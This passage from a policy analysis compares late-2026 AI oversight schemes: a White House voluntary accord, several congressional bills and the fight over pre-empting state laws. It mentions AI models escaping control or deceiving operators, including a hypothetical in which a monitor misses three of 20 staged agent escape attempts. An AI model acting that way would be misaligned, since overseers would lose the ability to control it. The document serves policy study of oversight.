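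CEN and CENELEC still aimed to have the remaining standards ready by the end of 2026, which would give companies nearly a year before the duties for hiring and credit begin. Another 18-month delay would push the standards to mid-2028, after those duties have started. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

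## The next rules: the White House accord and the bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general AI law like the EU's. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier models. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Lawmakers from both parties have introduced bills that would make testing compulsory, but they disagree about who should do the testing and who could stop a release.

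### Four layers of control

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text of the accord, which has four layers. In the first, technical layer, each company must monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

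Suppose a company runs a program that monitors its AI agents for attempts to leave their test environment. The internal team stages 20 escape attempts, and the program misses three. The auditor repeats the exercise and gets the same result, which goes to the board committee. Nothing in the accord determines whether three misses in 20 are acceptable. The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a company with lower standards can pass its audit more easily.

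Until now, NIST, the Energy Department and Homeland Security had drafted most of the federal government's AI guardrails. Under the accord, the companies write them and will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. None of the accord's four layers gives NIST or CAISI a task. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither sets up a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

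The companies know their models best, and six of them can revise a standard faster than a European committee. But unlike a consensus standards body, the signatories don't have to balance interests or hear appeals. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) also warns that joint standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Company lawyers may therefore hesitate to approve the most useful agreements, such as a common test result at which every company would delay a release.

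No regulator can fine a company just for ignoring the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that misled customers by claiming to follow it, and California could enforce the commitments against a developer that copied them into its SB 53 framework. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring reads this as stopping short of support for immediate legislation and notes that President Biden also negotiated voluntary safety commitments with AI companies in 2023.

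### The first deadlines

The September text contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters story.

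Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Qualified auditors may be scarce, as they were for the Pentagon's certification scheme. They will also start without an agreed list of requirements, although California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

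Two of the signatories had already promised something more demanding. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to it, and Sam Altman soon did the same for OpenAI, according to an Associated Press report published by New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Evaluators who see daily work are harder to mislead than auditors who review records once a year, but each company can still end the arrangement.

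### Who would test, write the rules and stop a release

Four bills represent the main alternatives to self-policing. The table sets them beside the accord.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who writes the rules | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company, with an auditor it hires | The companies together | The company |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | Congress sets the duty to take part; the department recommends permanent rules | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing |
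| FRONTIER Act | The developer and, for the largest, a licensed outside verifier | Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Commerce, with the Defense Department, the NSA and others | The NSA, if it finishes its review on time |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI, with the developer's consent | CAISI, as voluntary guidance | Nobody |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025), exactly a year before the companies signed the accord. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS once proposed, would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused,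 or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day.

The department's tests would go far beyond NNSA's current work on nuclear knowledge. They would estimate how likely a model is to escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help an adversary make weapons. The listed dangers also include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, and weapons laboratories have no obvious way to test for these.

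S. 2938 sets no pass mark for the tests. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would use the results to advise Congress. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and update it every year. After the 90 days for setting up, at most 270 days would remain for testing before the first plan was due. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's sequence is close to the one Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recommend, in which a government first compels disclosure and sets limits once it has evidence.

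The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger text. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they introduced one part of it as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

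| Developer | Definition | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire a yearly auditor; register with Commerce |
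| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The main ones would be due within 180 days, less time than BIS took just to propose its reporting rule.

The yearly auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as under the accord, while the verifier would have to judge whether the framework was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Each organisation that applied for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Two verifiers could reach different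 conclusions about the same model, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers some protection against that. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and would lose their licence if models they had approved proved inadequately protected, unless they had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient remedy. But people harmed in a catastrophe could not sue a verifier except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That immunity might persuade more organisations to apply, but it also removes a reason for verifiers to be careful.

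Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would examine each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change, according to MeriTalk. The reviews would cover serious cyber threats and whether a model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would be compulsory, unlike the reviews under Executive Order 14409.

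The Future of AI Innovation Act would leave testing voluntary. It would establish CAISI in law under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, and the centre would assess American and rival AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan and Obernolte included its text in their June draft, which would also authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The part of the draft that became the FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role.

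### One model under each scheme

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to release it on April 1. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations, and the developer is large enough to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Testers find that the model is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks. Assume each scheme is fully in force.

Under the accord, the company's internal team or its auditor might discover the problem and tell the board committee. The company would then decide what to do, and the accord would impose no legal penalty if it released the model on April 1.

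Under S. 2938, the developer would already have joined the Energy Department's programme. The department's red team would find the hacking ability and describe it in its report. The developer could still release the model, because the bill requires it only to take part. The bill sets no time limit for testing and doesn't specify whether a developer has "participated" before the tests are finished, so the department might argue that the release must wait. If the developer skipped the programme, released the model on April 1 and joined on May 1, it would owe at least $30 million for the 30 days in between.

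Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would give the NSA access on March 1. The agency would have until March 31 to finish its review and could extend it once, until April 30. If it recommended a stronger filter against hacking requests, the developer would generally have to install one before the release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This prevents the agency from blocking a product indefinitely, but the most complicated models, which take the longest to test, are the most likely to reach the public before the review is finished.

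The FRONTIER Act does not require government approval before a routine release. The developer would publish its report on the model by April 1 and start selling the model. The verifier would have continuous access to the company's records and staff, must report at least every six months, and could warn of a danger before or after the release. Suppose it concludes on April 10 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

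| Date | Step under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| April 13 | Last day for the verifier to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce (72 hours) |
| April 15 | In this example, the Secretary issues a provisional order suspending the model |
| April 18 | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| April 25 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| May 25 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
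| May 30 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it (45 days) |
| August 28 | A final order issued on May 30 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings (90 days) |

Ignoring the order for ten days could cost the developer up to $100 million, and anyone who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. If the verifier found weaknesses but no imminent danger, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to answer.

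Under the Future of AI Innovation Act, CAISI would find the hacking ability if the developer had agreed to a test. It would tell the developer, which could release the model on April 1.

S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, like the BIS proposal of 2024, would not cover a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

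### Lessons from the June order

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would correct several faults in Commerce's June order against Anthropic. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis, and the Secretary would have to state the conditions for ending the restriction. At its hearing, the developer would see the information behind the order, and the public would get a redacted copy of any final order. If Commerce has published testing methods, its staff would have to apply them to the model before making the finding.

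The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as the concern about foreign military intelligence in Secretary Lutnick's June letter.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give officials less power. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to a Politico story summarised in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has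 an interest in such limits after the June order. A judge would provide the independent check that was missing then, but might struggle to assess a technical danger within hours.

### Testing and licensing in one body

Under the American AI Security Act, the agency that tests a model would in effect also decide whether the developer may release it. The main advantage is that the test results would inform the decision, as CAISI's apparently did not in June. An agency that has spent 30 days examining a model also understands its results better than an official who reads a summary. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, and NNSA's tests of Claude support his point about clearances.

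The arguments against a combined body resemble those that ended the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Department promotes AI through its Genesis Mission, while S. 2938 would have it test AI companies' products, and the NSA could have uses for a model that hacks well. Developers may also reveal less to a tester that can block a release. A regulator that has to defend its decisions in court may prefer tests that are easy to defend over ones that explore unfamiliar dangers.

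S. 2938 would have the Energy Department gather evidence and then advise Congress whether permanent oversight should go to an existing agency, a new office or a new agency. The FRONTIER Act would divide oversight among private verifiers, an Under Secretary who licenses them and a Secretary who can issue orders. Its weak point is that verifiers would have a commercial relationship with the companies that hire them. GAO, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

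Another option is to keep the work in government but separate the offices. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI to lead the development of mandatory requirements and wants a permanent new office in Commerce to enforce them, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. This resembles the split between NIOSH and OSHA and carries the same risk that recommendations go unused. Requiring the enforcement office to accept or reject each recommendation by a deadline, and to publish its reasons, would reduce that risk. But both offices would still answer to the Secretary of Commerce, so CAISI would need legal protection for its findings to have influence when they conflict with the Secretary's wishes.

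### The fight over state laws

The sharpest dispute in Congress is about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date but is narrower, covering only developers' duties to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Its sponsors aimed it at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

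States could still enforce general laws, protect children, set terms for their own purchases and regulate the companies that use AI, so Texas's ban on using AI to discriminate would probably survive. State attorneys general could also opt in to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Technology groups argue that differing state rules are expensive to follow, while Democrats have largely resisted weakening the laws of California, Illinois and New York, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The groups have a fair point about frontier models, because a developer normally releases the same model in every state, and three reporting systems with different deadlines and definitions would add work without necessarily improving safety.

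The timing of the FRONTIER Act gives its critics a strong argument. The bill sets no delay for its override of state law, but large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that time California might be unable to enforce its own requirement. The duty to retain a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for a client, so an administration could keep the duty from ever taking effect by licensing nobody. Unfinished regulations could also disappear after a change of president, as the BIS reporting rule did. Congress could avoid this problem by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

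Anthropic's position also changed. In June, the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law, but the draft it circulated by October would override some state laws. The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The federal rules would become a minimum, and California could add to them. Developers would still face some of the patchwork of state laws they object to. The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, so the bill could lose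 its Republican co-author.

### What the elections change

None of the four bills has become law, and like the DNA screening bills they will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on introduction. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors from both parties as of mid-November. The American AI Security Act is before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. The Great American AI Act, which contains the text on CAISI, was a discussion draft, and its sponsors have introduced only the FRONTIER part, as a separate bill. Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may still act on AI chip exports before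 the session ends.

The elections of November 3, 2026, gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. This makes a broad override of state laws less likely and helps Trahan's revised version.

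Democrats still can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump, who favours what he calls corporate "self-policing", could veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump might be more willing to sign a bill that gave the companies' accord legal force, since he has signed a text that anticipates such a law.

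The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Democrats have competing plans. Senator Mark Warner proposes a testing and verification process led by NIST, which would bring the agency closer to regulation than any of the four main bills would. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

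Committees may also compete for control of AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one. The new House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

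Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The Texas result matters for AI because only the attorney general enforces that state's AI act.
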